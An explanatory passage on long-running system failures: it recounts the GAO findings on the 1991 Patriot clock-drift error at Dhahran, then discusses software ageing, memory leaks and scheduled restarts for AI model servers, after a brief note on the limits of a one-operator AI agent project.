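The project had one human operator and no comparison period without the harness, and the models and tools improved over the eight months. Claude helped Helwig build and operate the system, and derived the paper's numbers from the logs. Outsiders can inspect the code but not the logs, which contain details of the project. Helwig has published plans for two 14-day tests, one without the memory reminders and one without the health check. These would provide the missing comparison, but only for this project unless others repeat them.

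### The Patriot clock error at Dhahran

The best-known failure from running a system too long occurred in a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, which did not use machine learning. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, the battery failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US government's audit office, traces the failure to a rounding error that grew for as long as the computer stayed on.

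After detecting a missile, the radar predicted where it would appear next and looked only in that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and on the time. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software converted the count to seconds using 24-bit registers. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. GAO's figures match a computer that cuts the binary value short, which makes each tenth of a second too small by

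$$0.1-\frac{209{,}715}{2^{21}}\approx 9.5\times10^{-8}\ \text{seconds}$$

An hour contains 36,000 tenths of a second, so the clock fell behind by about 0.0034 seconds per hour. A Scud travels several metres in that time. GAO gives these results:

| Hours since start-up | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
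| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

These distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. Army officials said the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours, but the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

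The error depended on how long the battery had been running, not on how many missiles it had tracked. It would have been just as large after four days with nothing to track. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, but a restart does not reverse drift in analog memory.

The Army knew about the problem before the attack on Dhahran. The Patriot's designers had expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours, but in the Gulf it guarded fixed sites continuously. On February 11, the office responsible for the Patriot received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours. Officials thought the Israeli case was unusual, but they released corrected software on February 16. On February 21 they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not specify a number of hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February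 26, the day after the attack.

The warning came from Israel partly because Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their systems. American commanders had recorders but did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the systems down. Software updates may also have helped hide the fault. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each installation required shutting the system down for at least one to two hours, which would have reset the clock.

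### Software ageing and scheduled restarts

Engineers use the term software ageing when a running program gets worse because of the state it builds up, while its code stays the same. In a memory leak, for example, the program reserves memory for a task and never releases it. A program may also leave files or network connections open until the operating system refuses to open more, or break its free memory into pieces too small to use. Rounding errors can also add up, as they did in the Patriot missile system.

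The software that serves an AI model can age in these ways even if the weights are frozen. Suppose a server has 20 gigabytes of spare memory and leaks one megabyte per request. It will run out of memory after 20,000 requests, which takes 20 hours at a thousand requests an hour. This leak stops when there are no requests. But if a background check runs every second and leaks 10 kilobytes each time, the server will run out of memory after about 23 days, even if nobody uses it. These numbers are illustrative, and public measurements of ageing in AI servers seem to be scarce.

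A restart clears the accumulated state, so operators often schedule restarts before a program fails. Engineers call this software rejuvenation. The interval is a compromise, because each restart interrupts the service. For the Patriot, with 90 seconds per restart, it would have worked out as follows:

| Time between restarts | Share of time offline | Largest shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
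| 2 hours | 1.2% | 14 m |
| 8 hours | 0.3% | 55 m |
| 20 hours | 0.1% | 137 m |

An operator with several batteries or servers can restart them one at a time while the others keep working. An AI server also has to reload its weights and loses any prompt caches held in working memory, so the first requests after a restart may be slow.

Restarting can also help locate a fault. If the same model answers correctly after a restart, the stored weights are probably intact, and the fault was in the running program or in the copy of the weights in working memory. If the error remains, it may come from something the program reloads, such as a wrong note in a memory store. A restart can't repair the note, and an agent may load it again within seconds.

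Scheduled restarts limit the damage from a fault but don't fix the fault, and they work only if the operator knows roughly how long the system can safely run. Officials told GAO that the Patriot had since gone through an endurance test, which checks for problems that appear only after long operation. Testers can sometimes find these problems sooner. If they had set the Patriot's counter to 3.6 million tenths of a second at start-up, they could have seen the 100-hour error within minutes. To find a leak that grows with requests, testers have to send the requests, but they can send a month's worth in a day.
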